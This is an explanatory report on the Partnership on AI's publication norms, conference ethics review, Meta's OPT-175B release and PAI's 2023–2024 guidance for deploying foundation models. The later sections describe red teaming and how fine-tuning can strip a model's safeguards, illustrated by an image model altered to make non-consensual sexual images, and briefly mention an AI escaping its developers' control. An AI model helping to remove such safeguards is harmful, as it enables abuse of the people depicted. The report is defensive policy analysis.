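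Researchers can resubmit a rejected paper to another conference, which gives good papers a second chance but also makes dangerous ones harder to stop. A dangerous paper needs only one panel's approval, and nobody can take the knowledge back after publication. Nishi and colleagues propose that researchers confidentially tell each new conference about earlier ethical concerns, so that an independent reviewer can consider them. But researchers can also skip conferences and put everything online. Campbell told Harris that this was one of the biggest obstacles to any set of norms, because a single team that disagrees can refuse to follow them and undo everyone else's restraint.

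## What became of the publication recommendations

The Partnership on AI (PAI) gives two examples of the white paper's influence on its Safety-Critical AI program page: an editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence* "endorsing the paper's recommendations", and Meta's citation of the white paper when it released the language model OPT-175B in 2022. Both claims have some basis, but the journal adopted a much narrower rule than PAI had proposed, and Meta cited PAI as a reason to disclose more about its model. Conferences made larger changes, but NeurIPS had introduced most of them before the white paper appeared.

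### The editorial

According to Srikumar et al., the journal's editors cited the white paper in their 2021 editorial and announced that they would begin requiring a statement on ethics and social impact for papers that involved identifying or detecting people, or related data on their behavior or economic circumstances.

The journal's rule fits many of the white paper's examples of harm. But PAI had asked for a discussion of consequences in every paper, whatever its subject. The rule would not require a statement from researchers who build a system that finds security flaws in software, although their work could help criminals more than many papers on faces would.

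The endorsement was also not entirely independent. Liesbeth Venema, who worked at the journal, was one of the nine outsiders PAI credited with significant contributions to the white paper. This was not improper, since PAI invites people who can act on the results, but it makes the editorial weak evidence that the white paper persuaded anyone who had not helped with it.

### OPT-175B

Meta's OPT models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and Meta built the largest to match OpenAI's GPT-3. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote that they were following PAI's "recommendations for individual researchers" and guidance from NIST. They gave this as their reason for publishing their code and a training logbook, and for giving researchers access to the model's weights (its trained parameters).

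Meta's team did best at reporting computing power, one of the three things PAI's first recommendation asked researchers to disclose. They trained the largest model on 992 graphics processors and estimated its carbon emissions at 75 tons, compared with 500 tons for GPT-3 and 380 for DeepMind's Gopher. They added that the total was about twice as high counting experiments, smaller models and downtime. They also reported that hardware failures forced them to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months, a kind of detail that researchers usually leave out.

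They also said they wanted other researchers to be able to study a model of this size, because only a few well-funded laboratories had full access to one.

Zhang and colleagues' discussion of consequences was candid but incomplete. On a test of social stereotypes, where a higher score is worse, OPT-175B scored 69.5 and GPT-3 67.2. OPT-175B also produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. Zhang and colleagues decided not to apply known methods for reducing toxicity because their goal was to replicate GPT-3, and they concluded that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment". However, the main text of their paper does not discuss how someone might use the model for propaganda or fraud, which had been OpenAI's main worry about GPT-2.

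Meta let anyone download the models with up to 66 billion parameters. It offered the largest one on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a license that barred commercial use. PAI had listed restrictions on audience and license among its release options, but Zhang and colleagues did not credit PAI for these restrictions. They said they wanted people to measure the model's limitations before companies used such models commercially.

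It's hard to tell whether the white paper changed any of this. Meta had already released several large language models, so openness was not new to it. PAI's advice could plausibly have reached the OPT team through Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's AI research laboratory. She attended a PAI workshop on ethics review in February 2022, and the OPT team thanked her for supporting their project inside the company. Meta, then called Facebook, had also helped to found PAI. Both of PAI's examples therefore come from organizations that were already close to it.

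### From impact statements to checklists

NeurIPS began its experiment in 2020, a year before the white paper, by requiring a broader impact statement in every submitted paper. Nanayakkara and colleagues noted that the statement did not count toward the page limit. Authors could declare that the requirement did not apply to them, and some wrote only "Not applicable".

Ashurst and colleagues found that the statements in accepted papers differed widely between fields. Nearly a quarter of optimization papers opted out, compared with 2% of applications papers. Statements in language processing papers averaged 340 words, or 223 without the unusually long one in the GPT-3 paper. Those in computer vision papers averaged only 166, even though facial recognition had attracted some of the strongest criticism in AI. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative." Word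 counts are a crude measure of honesty, but researchers who read the statements closely found a similar tendency toward the positive.

Margarita Boyarskaya of New York University and her colleagues studied a small sample of early statements. Some authors treated a technical advance as a benefit to society in itself, or listed benefits to offset the harms. Others blamed biased data and took no responsibility for the system that used it. But they also found authors who admitted uncertainty and considered a wide range of people their work might affect.

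In the same year, NeurIPS let reviewers flag papers for a separate group of ethics experts. The conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds after this review, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Reviewers flagged about 300 papers in 2021, but rejections on ethical grounds remained very rare.

NeurIPS replaced the impact statement with a checklist in 2021. The checklist covers reproducibility and research ethics, and includes a question about whether the authors discussed potential negative effects on society. Ashurst and colleagues report that the organizers had surveyed authors, looked at practices in other fields, and considered opinions from the December 2020 workshop on broader impacts. The organizers concluded that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility.

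PAI's Rosie Campbell had helped organize that workshop, so PAI had a small part in the change. The white paper did not contribute, because NeurIPS announced the checklist on March 26, 2021, six weeks before PAI published the paper, which cites the checklist as a model.

Other conferences then followed NeurIPS. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for the main conferences on language processing, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one and drew on two others from its field. The International Conference on Machine Learning referred readers of its 2025 rules to the NeurIPS guidelines for a fuller explanation of ethical problems (ICML). Neither body named PAI as a source. Ethics review also spread slowly. Srikumar et al. pointed out that at the end of 2022, most AI conferences and journals still had none, including the leading computer vision conferences.

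### The rules in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS had the same rules on social impact in both years. Authors had to complete the checklist but did not need a separate section on broader impacts. The organizers still expected them to consider possible harms, which they could discuss anywhere in the paper (NeurIPS). This discussion had to fit within the page limit unless it belonged in the supplementary material. Unlike in 2020, authors who wanted to add a paragraph about misuse might therefore have to cut one about their results.

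NeurIPS's code of ethics is more demanding than its checklist. In the 2026 version, NeurIPS tells authors to communicate the known or expected consequences of their research, and to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. Researchers who expose a security flaw should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. NeurIPS also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

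The NeurIPS handbook's suggested reading on societal impact includes PAI's practices for synthetic media, which came from its media program, but not the white paper.

ICML has kept a form of impact statement. In its 2026 rules, it tells authors who use copyrighted data to address the copyright issue in that statement, and it gives reviewers categories of ethical concern, such as privacy and compliance with the law (ICML). These protections are useful, but they mostly concern how researchers obtain and handle data, while PAI's paper was about what other people might do with the results.

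### The workshop with CIFAR and the Ada Lovelace Institute

PAI kept working on conference practice after the white paper. On February 16, 2022, it held a three-hour workshop with CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies how data and AI affect society. The 29 participants included past conference organizers, ethics specialists, and researchers from Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Apple and DeepMind. The three hosts published the results that July in *A Culture of Ethical AI*.

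Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had co-chaired the 2021 ethics review at NeurIPS, told the workshop that many researchers still had an "over-the-wall" view of their work. They saw themselves as handing results to engineers, who were then responsible for any harm. She argued that this made little sense when companies employed so many of the researchers and could quickly move their work into products.

The participants disagreed about checklists. A list of specific questions can help researchers who don't know where to begin, but they may stop thinking once they have answered every item. Most participants favored using checklists together with open-ended statements. They also proposed that conferences:

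- train authors and reviewers with practical exercises instead of lectures;
- invite people affected by AI, and pay them for their time;
- give awards to papers that combine strong technical work with careful thought about ethics; and
- slow down publication, for example with rolling deadlines and a chance to revise rejected papers.

Kristy Milland, a former crowdworker who had become a labor lawyer, drew attention to crowdworkers, whom the white paper had largely left out. They label the data that many AI systems learn from, often for low pay and without credit. She urged researchers to treat studies that rely on crowdworkers as research on human subjects, and to publish the terms on which they hired the workers.

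Participants who had run ethics reviews reported that reviewers flagged some harmless papers and missed others that deserved attention. The separate panel in PAI's sixth recommendation would depend on the same flags. One suggestion was that authors resubmitting a rejected paper include the earlier reviews. Nishi and colleagues were still proposing something similar in 2026.

The hosts called their report a "menu of options" and asked organizers to write to them if they tried anything from it. None of the conference rules described above credits the report. In December 2022, several participants and contributors to the white paper published a follow-up comment, Srikumar et al., again in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It called for more studies of ethics review, more experiments with it, and regular meetings where organizers could compare results. It also suggested that conferences start with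 voluntary statements, since authors have less reason to game a process they chose to join. That is sensible for a conference trying ethics review for the first time, though authors with something to hide are less likely to volunteer.

### How the six recommendations have fared

The first recommendation, to report more in every paper, has come closest to common practice. The main machine learning and language processing conferences now require authors to answer questions about social impact, and often about computing resources. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers would also appear with their completed checklists, starting with EMNLP, a major language processing conference. This lets readers see what authors declared about impacts and computing resources. A misleading answer can get a paper rejected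 before review.

But ticking a box takes less thought than writing a discussion, and many papers on AI agents that attack computer systems do not mention misuse. PAI also wanted researchers to include this information in preprints and blog posts, where conferences cannot require it.

There is much less evidence on the second recommendation, which was to make discussing consequences a normal part of research. Conferences and workshops on the subject attract people who are already interested. Participants at the 2022 workshop described some researchers as enthusiastic, others as willing but unprepared, and others as convinced that ethics was not their job. PAI had found a similar range of opinion before it wrote the white paper. Nobody seems to have measured how often laboratories hold the kind of seminars PAI recommended.

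Early review, the third recommendation, is not yet standard. Stanford's review of funding applications shows that it can work, and some companies have introduced their own reviews. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, mentions in a footnote that several PAI partners were "already trialling processes" based on PAI's project. It does not name the partners or describe the processes, so it's impossible to check what became of these trials. The small number of changes to papers flagged at ICLR suggests that early review remains too rare or too weak.

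The fourth recommendation was for research leaders to commend people who identify risks. Conferences have adopted the closest equivalent. NeurIPS tells reviewers that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations and possible harms, and repeats this in its 2026 guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets (NeurIPS). This protects an author from a hostile reviewer, but a doctoral student who finds a problem still depends on her professor's reaction. There is no good evidence on whether professors and managers have become more welcoming when someone raises a risk.

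Conferences have only partly adopted the fifth recommendation, that peer reviewers judge how well authors discuss consequences. NeurIPS lets reviewers consult its checklist and tells them to give credit for candor. But it also tells them that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason to reject a paper, so in practice authors risk very little by writing a thin paragraph about misuse.

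Separate ethics review, the sixth recommendation, is now established at the largest machine learning conferences. NeurIPS had it before the white paper, so PAI's recommendation did not start the practice. PAI wanted ethics review kept apart from the assessment of the paper, but at NeurIPS the ethics reviewers effectively join the committee already making that assessment. The panels also spend much of their effort on consent, privacy and legal compliance, whereas PAI mainly wanted them to decide how to publish dangerous results.

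The recommendations to conferences have done better than those to research leaders, partly because conferences publish their rules, which makes their progress easier to see. Conferences can also reject papers that ignore the rules, while PAI could only try to persuade professors and managers.

### Safety and secrecy in company laboratories

Companies have continued to publish papers but have been much less willing to share their models. Ashurst and colleagues found that about 39% of the papers at NeurIPS in 2020 had at least one author from industry. When Meta released OPT in 2022, the organizations behind the other language models with more than 100 billion parameters either kept them in-house or sold access through an online interface, according to Zhang and colleagues.

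A paid interface can limit misuse, as the Partnership on AI (PAI) had noted, but it is also an ordinary way to sell software without giving competitors a copy. A company worried only about misuse could make the same choice as one that cared only about profit. PAI had foreseen early in the project that companies could use concern about misuse as a pretext for commercial decisions.

By 2026 the debate had shifted to models with strong hacking abilities, which companies offered first to selected organizations. The case for restricting these models is stronger than it was for GPT-2, because people who maintain important software can use early access to find and repair flaws before attackers get the model. Coordinated disclosure relies on the same reasoning, which did not apply to GPT-2 because there was no comparable flaw to repair.

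Restricted access also has commercial advantages. It lets a company decide which customers get the best tools and makes it harder for rivals to study the product. Aspen Digital had called for common rules for access, which would leave companies less room to favor particular customers. Outsiders rarely see how these decisions are made, and Srikumar et al. had already listed the lack of transparency in corporate research reviews as a concern in 2022.

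What a company withholds is better evidence of its motives than its press releases are. Keeping a hacking model's weights private makes misuse harder, but keeping its safety test results private mostly makes criticism harder, unless the details would help an attacker. The amount of computing power used in training is a less clear case, because competitors would like to know it but it also helps outsiders judge the risk. Announcing in advance what would end the restriction, as in PAI's timed and evented releases, is also a good sign, since a company with purely commercial reasons would have little to gain from such a promise.

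Most companies probably have both motives, and a restriction can be justified even if it is profitable. PAI's influence on these restrictions is much harder to establish. Its program page names only one laboratory, Meta, as having used the white paper, and Meta used it to explain a release. Rosie Campbell had moved to OpenAI by December 2022, so at least one person took the workstream's ideas into a leading laboratory, but that doesn't show that the ideas affected its decisions. Limited early access also resembles a practice security researchers had followed for years before PAI took up the subject.

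## The 2023 guidance for safe foundation model deployment

The Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment is a set of voluntary practices for organizations that develop large AI models and make them available to others. The practices cover a model from initial planning to retirement. PAI released the guidance for public comment on October 24, 2023, as its attempt at the deployment protocols that the 2021 white paper had called for.

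PAI wrote the guidance for model providers, the organizations that train foundation models. PAI defines a foundation model as one that has generally applicable functions and can serve many applications. The models behind ChatGPT are an example. The guidance also covers a provider's own chatbots and other interfaces, but not the products that other companies build on its models. PAI concentrated on providers because their decisions affect everyone who builds on their work, and because they had little regulation or shared practice to follow.

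### From "Shared Protocols" to guidance

PAI formed a steering committee for its Safety-Critical AI program in December 2022. Its members included people from the AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta. Others came from the ACLU, the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, the Alan Turing Institute in London and the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto. Anthropic took part although PAI did not list it as a partner in its annual report for 2023.

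In April 2023 PAI announced that it would develop "Shared Protocols" for large models. *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety* argued that voluntary norms were worth considering because nobody yet knew the technology's full effects. PAI expected the protocols to cover testing, monitoring and oversight, "including the possibility of halting deployment."

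IBM hosted the first workshop that month. PAI scheduled a board session on the subject for July 12 and 13, according to its *Responsible Generative AI. Let's get started …*. The directors consulted experts in fields including civil rights, media and labor about how to make providers more transparent and accountable. In its July statement *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023), PAI welcomed the voluntary commitments that the White House had just obtained from AI companies, but argued that more people needed to help turn them into practical rules.

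PAI also set up a working group in July to develop the text, according to Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). Madhulika Srikumar, by then PAI's lead for AI safety, ran the project. Of the thirteen members from outside PAI's staff, eight worked for Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other five came from research and policy organizations: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Center for Governance of AI, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. No civil rights group or labor union had a member in the group, although the ACLU sat on the steering committee.

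By October the "protocols" had become "guidance", a more accurate name for a non-binding text. PAI launched it at its first Policy Forum in London, eight days before the UK's AI Safety Summit. Partnership on AI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety* explained beforehand that the forum was part of the AI Fringe, a series of independent events around the summit. The public had until January 15, 2024, to comment on the guidance.

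PAI's website carries endorsements from ten people, including Joelle Pineau of Meta and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. All ten had served on PAI's board, the steering committee or the working group. Their praise suggests that the participants were satisfied, but it is weak evidence of what anyone else thought.

### How a provider finds its guidelines

On the website for *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a provider chooses one of three model types and one of four release types. The site then displays a list of practices for that pair. The model types are:

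- **Specialized Narrow Purpose:** models for "narrowly defined tasks or purposes" with limited general capabilities and a lower potential for harm. PAI's example is a music generator.
- **Advanced Narrow and General Purpose:** models that generate text, images, audio or video, general-purpose models such as chatbots, and some narrow models for science and other high-consequence fields. PAI's examples include GPT-4, Claude, Llama and systems that imitate voices.
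- **Paradigm-shifting or Frontier:** "cutting edge general purpose models that significantly advance capabilities" beyond the current state of the art. PAI's only example is "extremely large multimodal models", meaning models that work with several kinds of data, such as text and images.

PAI supplies questions for identifying each type of model, and a model can belong to a type without meeting every criterion. For the frontier type, the provider asks whether the model is significantly more capable than existing ones, whether its size or computing power greatly exceeds current standards, whether it shows unusual abilities to learn by itself, and whether people can use it to execute commands or act directly in the real world. PAI advises providers that can't decide between two types to choose the more capable one.

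GPT-4 was among the most capable models available in October 2023, but PAI put it in the middle category. The frontier category was therefore mainly for models that did not exist yet.

The release types describe who can use the model and how:

- **Open Access:** the provider publicly releases key components, including at least the weights, so that others can run and modify the model themselves. It may charge for a commercial license.
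- **Restricted API and Hosted Access:** people use the model through an interface that the provider controls, without getting a copy. An API is an interface that lets other software use the model.
- **Closed Development:** only the provider's own staff and a few outside testers have access, before any public release.
- **Research Release:** the provider shares a model or demonstration so that others can study an idea. It would need significant further work before commercial use.

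A provider that releases a model in stages should choose the current stage and return to the guidance before the next one. It should also return after a major update, such as adding video to a text-only model. PAI thus made staged release, a subject of the GPT-2 debate, a normal part of product planning.

PAI wrote 22 guidelines in all. The number that applies to each pair varies widely:

| Model type | Open | Restricted | Research | Closed |
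|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 10 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Frontier | none, only advice to wait | 22 | 13 | 8 |

PAI describes the guidance as more extensive for more capable models and for more widely available releases. This is mostly true for capability, but less consistently true for availability. An open release of an advanced model has no more guidelines than restricted access does, and an open release of a specialized model has one fewer. However, the practices within each guideline do change.

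The closed column is surprisingly short. A company that keeps a frontier model in-house has no guideline on monitoring it or reporting incidents, although its own staff could misuse the model or cause an accident with it. The list also seems to contain an editing mistake. The text under the heading on security vulnerabilities covers a different guideline, so the practices for preventing theft of an unreleased frontier model are missing.

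### The 22 guidelines

The version for public comment, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, arranges the guidelines in four groups:

| Group | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| Research and development (5) | Look for new risks; develop and release the model in steps; find security weaknesses; write a "pre-systems card"; set up risk management |
| Before deployment (6) | Evaluate the model internally; let outsiders evaluate it; carry out red teaming; report publicly on the model; write documentation for developers; restrict unsafe uses |
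| After deployment (4) | Monitor the model; report incidents; decide how to retire it; help develop standards for transparency reports |
| Societal impact (7) | Support inspection by third parties; treat data workers fairly; assess effects on human rights; collect feedback; measure environmental effects; disclose synthetic content; assess severe risks to jobs |

Most guidelines contain two levels of practice. Baseline practices are the "suggested minimum" for meeting the guidance, while recommended practices go further "where applicable". For an advanced model, testing for ways to steal or manipulate it is a baseline practice, and paying outsiders who discover such flaws is a recommended one. The provider of a frontier model with restricted access has about 60 baseline practices to follow.

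Testing before release includes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model cause harm. For advanced models, PAI wants both the company's own staff and independent experts to do this throughout development. It recommends choosing outside testers who are independent and have an incentive to find flaws, and it makes this part of the baseline for frontier models with restricted access.

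PAI mainly asks providers to disclose a "key ingredient list", which can include the model's computing power, number of parameters, architecture and training data. Providers should also publish their test results and describe gaps in the tests. These disclosures go well beyond the white paper's short list for research papers and would be useful to competitors as well as safety researchers.

Under the guidance, the provider monitors how people use the model after release and gives staff and outsiders a secure way to report safety problems. The provider also notifies regulators and partners of critical incidents "according to established criteria", although PAI admits that responsibilities for incident reporting are still emerging. Sharing anonymized data with joint incident-tracking projects is only a recommendation.

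### A frontier model with restricted access

Suppose a company plans a model far more capable than anything available and wants to sell access through an API. All 22 guidelines apply. To meet the baseline, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. Before research begins, it writes a pre-systems card, which sets out the planned training data, safety tests, risk management and development team. It submits the card to regulators where the law requires that.
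2. It forecasts what the model will be able to do, then builds a smaller version. Staff test this version, fix the problems they find and update the forecast before going further.
3. It gives outside evaluators enough access, computing power and time to test the model properly before release.
4. It first deploys the model in a limited experiment to study the effects.
5. When it opens the API, it checks customers' identity or eligibility, filters content and limits how much each customer can use. It keeps testing whether people can get around these safeguards.
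6. It monitors use, including what happens when people combine the model with other models. If necessary, it restricts the model to fewer uses, suspends it or retires it permanently.

The company should also assess whether the model could cause severe harm to the labor market, and publish its findings and methods. PAI recommends a written "safety case", an argument that the model is safe enough to develop, though the baseline does not require one. A safety case is more demanding than a list of planned tests because the company has to explain why the evidence is sufficient.

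### An advanced model with open access

The 2023 guidance would class the invented laboratory's voice-cloning model as advanced. If the laboratory released the weights openly, 19 guidelines would apply. The three on stepwise development, the pre-systems card and the assessment of severe labor-market risks would not apply.

Many of the remaining practices would differ from those for the frontier model:

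| Subject | Frontier model, restricted access | Advanced model, open access |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the safeguards | Keep testing whether users can get around them | Before release, test whether further training can undo them |
| Preventing misuse | Check customers, filter content and limit use | Forbid harmful uses in the license, and build in safety features that are hard to remove |
| Monitoring | Monitor the deployed model continuously | Follow user feedback, for example on the software platform GitHub |
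| Withdrawing the model | Restrict, suspend or retire it | Stop hosting it, or change the license |
| Key ingredient list | Leave out details that would be too dangerous to share | No such exception |
| Helping third parties inspect the model and its training data | Baseline | Recommended |

Most of these changes arise because an open release is permanent. Once other people have copies, the laboratory cannot switch the model off, and PAI notes that the laboratory cannot decommission the systems they build with it. Testing before release therefore matters more. The laboratory could train a copy of the model to ignore its restrictions, as a fraudster might, and delay the release if this is easy.

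The laboratory should also provide ways to disclose that a recording is synthetic, such as an audible notice and a hidden signal that software can detect. Both would help honest users, but a fraudster with a copy of the model would try to remove them. Other safety features have the same weakness. PAI's minimum requirements include making them hard to remove, but PAI does not explain how to do so.

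If the laboratory released a simple music generator instead, only 10 guidelines would apply. It would no longer need outside evaluation, a separate red-teaming program, incident reporting or a human rights assessment. Monitoring would become a recommendation, and the laboratory could do it by reading comments in public forums. These reductions are sensible for a model that can do little harm, but they also give providers a strong incentive to describe their models as specialized.

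### Bias and bioweapons in one scheme

PAI included a map of 16 risks in the version for public comment. One axis separates risks in the model itself from risks in its applications, and the other separates known risks from speculative ones. The risks include bias, toxic language, disinformation, cyberattacks and instructions for making bioweapons. The map also covers poor treatment of data workers, privacy violations, environmental damage and overreliance on chatbots. PAI also marked which risks involve deliberate misuse and which mainly harm society or particular groups.

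This range is wider than in the white paper, whose examples left out cyberattacks and bioweapons. The map omits the risk of an AI system escaping its developers' control, which many safety researchers considered the most serious long-term risk. PAI warned that the map was incomplete, and providers are supposed to look for speculative risks that are not on it.

The practices also combine the two subjects. A company evaluating a frontier model tests for fairness and for novel risks in the same process, and its reviewers should include specialists in ethics, security, social science and safety. When it looks for new dangers, it considers harm to society together with "dangerous capabilities" such as persuasion.

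Fair treatment of data workers is one of only five subjects that apply to every pair with guidelines. Providers should make sure that crowdworkers and others who label data or check a model's output earn more than the local living wage. For a closed music generator, this is a baseline practice, while looking for new risks is only a recommendation. Low pay can harm workers even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model, so PAI had good reason not to make fair pay depend on the model's capabilities.

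At the launch, Srikumar described the guidance as a framework that "bridges different outlooks on risks among the AI scientific and ethics communities" (Partnership on AI (2023)). It brings both groups' concerns together, so a company that uses it can't easily treat one group's concerns as a substitute for the other's. But PAI did not rank the risks, so a provider with a small safety team gets no advice on whether to spend the last month before a release testing its model for bias or testing whether it helps with cyberattacks.

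### Objections to the design

PAI has no penalty for a provider that ignores the guidance or follows only the convenient parts. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, a member of the steering committee, supported the guidance but said "we urgently need updated regulation" to address the harms automated systems had already caused. She thought the guidance could help with models not yet tied to a use that clearly triggers regulation.

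PAI replies that the guidance is meant to complement regulation, not replace it. In comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Partnership on AI (2024) argued that providers can adopt voluntary practices immediately, while governments are still working on rules. This is a good reason to have guidance, but it gives a reluctant company no reason to follow it. PAI also planned to form a group to apply the guidance and report publicly on it each year. These reports would at least let outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct.

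The guidance also has no threshold at which a provider must stop. If evaluators find that a model gives a beginner substantial help in making a dangerous virus, under the guidance the company should "address identified risks and adapt deployment plans accordingly". It could cancel the release, or add a filter and continue. PAI asks each company to decide when it should not release a model, but does not suggest an answer.

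Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* makes the general case for thresholds that mark the measurable point where a specific dangerous scenario becomes possible. Such a threshold would give a company's safety staff something definite to cite when managers wanted to go ahead with a release. PAI asks providers to set clear thresholds for labor-market risks, but these determine when to disclose a risk, not when to stop.

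PAI doesn't directly answer this objection. It describes the guidelines as a starting point for more specific work, not complete instructions. Companies with very different products and attitudes to openness would probably have struggled to agree on a stopping point in 2023, which helps explain why the guidelines don't include one. But a company under commercial pressure is poorly suited to set its own limit.

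Providers also classify their own models, and nobody checks the result. If a company classifies a frontier model as "advanced" instead, three guidelines no longer apply under restricted access. The consequences are greater for an open release, because PAI advises providers to wait if the model is frontier but gives them 19 guidelines to follow if it is advanced. To limit this problem, PAI tells providers to choose the more capable type when in doubt, but it doesn't quantify key terms such as "significantly" and "greatly".

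This vagueness was partly deliberate. PAI did not want to judge risk by size or generality alone, and its 2024 comments noted that researchers disagreed about how well computing power tracks a frontier model's abilities. Numbers can mislead, but outsiders can check them more easily. PAI's question about real-world actions, taken literally, could also place an ordinary chatbot that sends emails in the frontier category.

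Another difficulty is that PAI defines the frontier relative to other models, so a model can leave the category when competitors catch up, even though it could help an attacker as much as before. Removing it is defensible if attackers already have equivalent tools or defenders have had time to prepare. But if competitors offer their models only through restricted interfaces, the first open release could still give attackers something new.

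The advice on open frontier models drew criticism from the opposite side. Boucher, a blogger with a background in trust and safety work, selected the options for a frontier model and open access on PAI's website. He summarized the resulting guidance as "don't do that" and doubted that it made sense in all situations. He preferred to let the communities that use the models choose their own approach to safety.

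PAI advises providers to begin with restricted access to frontier models and consider opening them later, "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated". It explained in the 2024 comments that a provider cannot reverse an open release and has difficulty monitoring what people do afterward, and that dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly in frontier models. PAI supports openness in general and opposes special restrictions on open models unless those models pose a greater risk than closed ones, or a risk that closed ones do not.

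Waiting is reasonable when a mistake would be permanent, but PAI does not describe what would count as an adequate safeguard, so a developer who wants to release a frontier model openly does not know what standard to meet. PAI is much less cautious about models outside the frontier category. Its advanced type includes models that could help people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and a provider may release the weights of these models after following the guidance's practices for an open release. PAI planned to refine its recommendations for open models in 2024.

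## The 2024 expansion of the guidance and who used it

PAI expanded its deployment guidance in 2024 with a report on open models in July and a set of checklists in November. The new material covers companies that the 2023 version left out, including those that adapt a model, host it for others to download or build products on it. No company appears to have said publicly that it follows either version. Meanwhile, governments and model providers were writing their own rules on the same subjects, some of which are binding.

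### What public comment changed

PAI expected to update the guidance in spring 2024, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Model Deployment Guidance Press Release*. But the public comments raised a problem that a few edits could not fix. According to a later summary of the feedback in Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a developer can't be the only one responsible for a model's safety once the model is widely available and easy to modify.

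Open models made the guidance more urgent. Developers released 149 new foundation models in 2023, and 65.7% of them were open, up from 33.3% in 2021 (Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*). On April 11, 2024, PAI and GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform where programmers share code, held a workshop with 50 experts on how to make open models safer without closing them. PAI planned to publish the results before the AI summit in Seoul that May, but published them on July 11 as *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*.

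PAI thanked 23 participants by name, including people from Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, the ACLU and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn. None worked for Meta, whose Llama models are among the best-known open ones, or for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face therefore apparently had no part in defining what hosting services should do, although GitHub did.

The report divides most of the work among four kinds of organization:

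- **Model providers** train a model and release its weights.
- **Model adapters** change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. One of PAI's examples is Meditron, a version of Llama for medicine.
- **Hosting services** such as Hugging Face and GitHub let people find and download models or their components. Some also run models for their users.
- **Application developers** build models into products such as chatbots.

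PAI lists 15 measures, ten to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. Model providers are mainly responsible for 12 of the measures, application developers for six and hosting services for five, with some overlap. Adapters are mainly responsible for only one, which they share with application developers, though they have a supporting role in seven others. This is strange for a report meant to look beyond model providers, because fine-tuning is one of the main ways to remove a model's safeguards. PAI expected adapters to need closer attention as their part of the industry matured.

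In November, the Partnership on AI (PAI) turned its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* into three checklists. The first covers frontier models that people use through an API and keeps all 22 guidelines from 2023. The second covers frontier models that a company builds into its own products without releasing them, a practice PAI thought might become more common. The third covers open models and contains the 15 measures from July.

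The open-model checklist covers more organizations than the 2023 guidelines but is less demanding. In 2023 PAI gave the provider of an advanced open model 19 guidelines, most with a suggested minimum. The new checklist sets no minimum, and it often describes what a company "can" or "could" do. It also leaves out fair pay for data workers, human rights assessments and environmental reporting, which fairness researchers had brought into the guidance. The 2023 guidelines are still on PAI's website, so a provider could follow both lists.

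### A fine-tuned model that causes harm

PAI acknowledged in April 2024 that research had not shown open models to be significantly riskier than closed ones, but it thought open models might make some kinds of abuse easier, particularly creating sexual images of real people without their consent. The July report uses this abuse as an example of how responsibility could be shared.

Suppose a company releases the weights of an image generator. An anonymous user fine-tunes it to turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images, and uploads the altered model to a hosting service. Someone else builds an app on it, and a man uses the app to humiliate a former colleague. PAI's measures would apply as follows:

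1. Before release, the provider removes explicit material from the training data and checks for known images of child abuse. It then fine-tunes a copy of its own model to see how easily a user could undo the safeguards. It can also add a hidden watermark to the model's images and forbid harmful uses in the license.
2. The adapter preserves the provider's safeguards and adds filters suited to the new purpose.
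3. The hosting service acts on complaints about the altered model. It can remove the model, make it harder to find or suspend the account that uploaded it. If the service also runs the model for users, it should monitor that use directly.
4. The app's developer filters the images, gives victims a way to report them and bans people who break the rules.
5. Social media platforms limit the spread of the pictures.
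6. Afterward, the provider considers whether to stop hosting the original model or change its license. The companies could also send anonymized details to the AI Incident Database.

The second step fails here because the adapter is causing the problem. PAI distinguishes deliberate misuse from recklessness, which matters a lot here because good documentation might help a medical company that weakened a filter by accident, but it would not stop someone who wanted the filter gone. The provider's safeguards may not stop that person either. Researchers are trying to design models that stop working when someone tampers with their safety features, but PAI described this work as early-stage.

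The hosting service probably has the best chance to limit the damage, since it can remove the altered model before more people download it, without monitoring what anyone does in private. PAI compared this problem to encrypted messaging, where companies can reduce some abuse without reading people's messages. But a hosting service can't recall copies already downloaded, and its penalties affect the registered user who uploaded the model more than the people who downloaded it.

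PAI also suggested that hosting services could review a model's documentation before accepting it. This might catch an openly advertised "undressing" model, but a dishonest user could describe the model as something else. Review would also be awkward for projects whose members often upload new versions, and PAI warned that it could make a hosting service look more like a publisher than a neutral platform.

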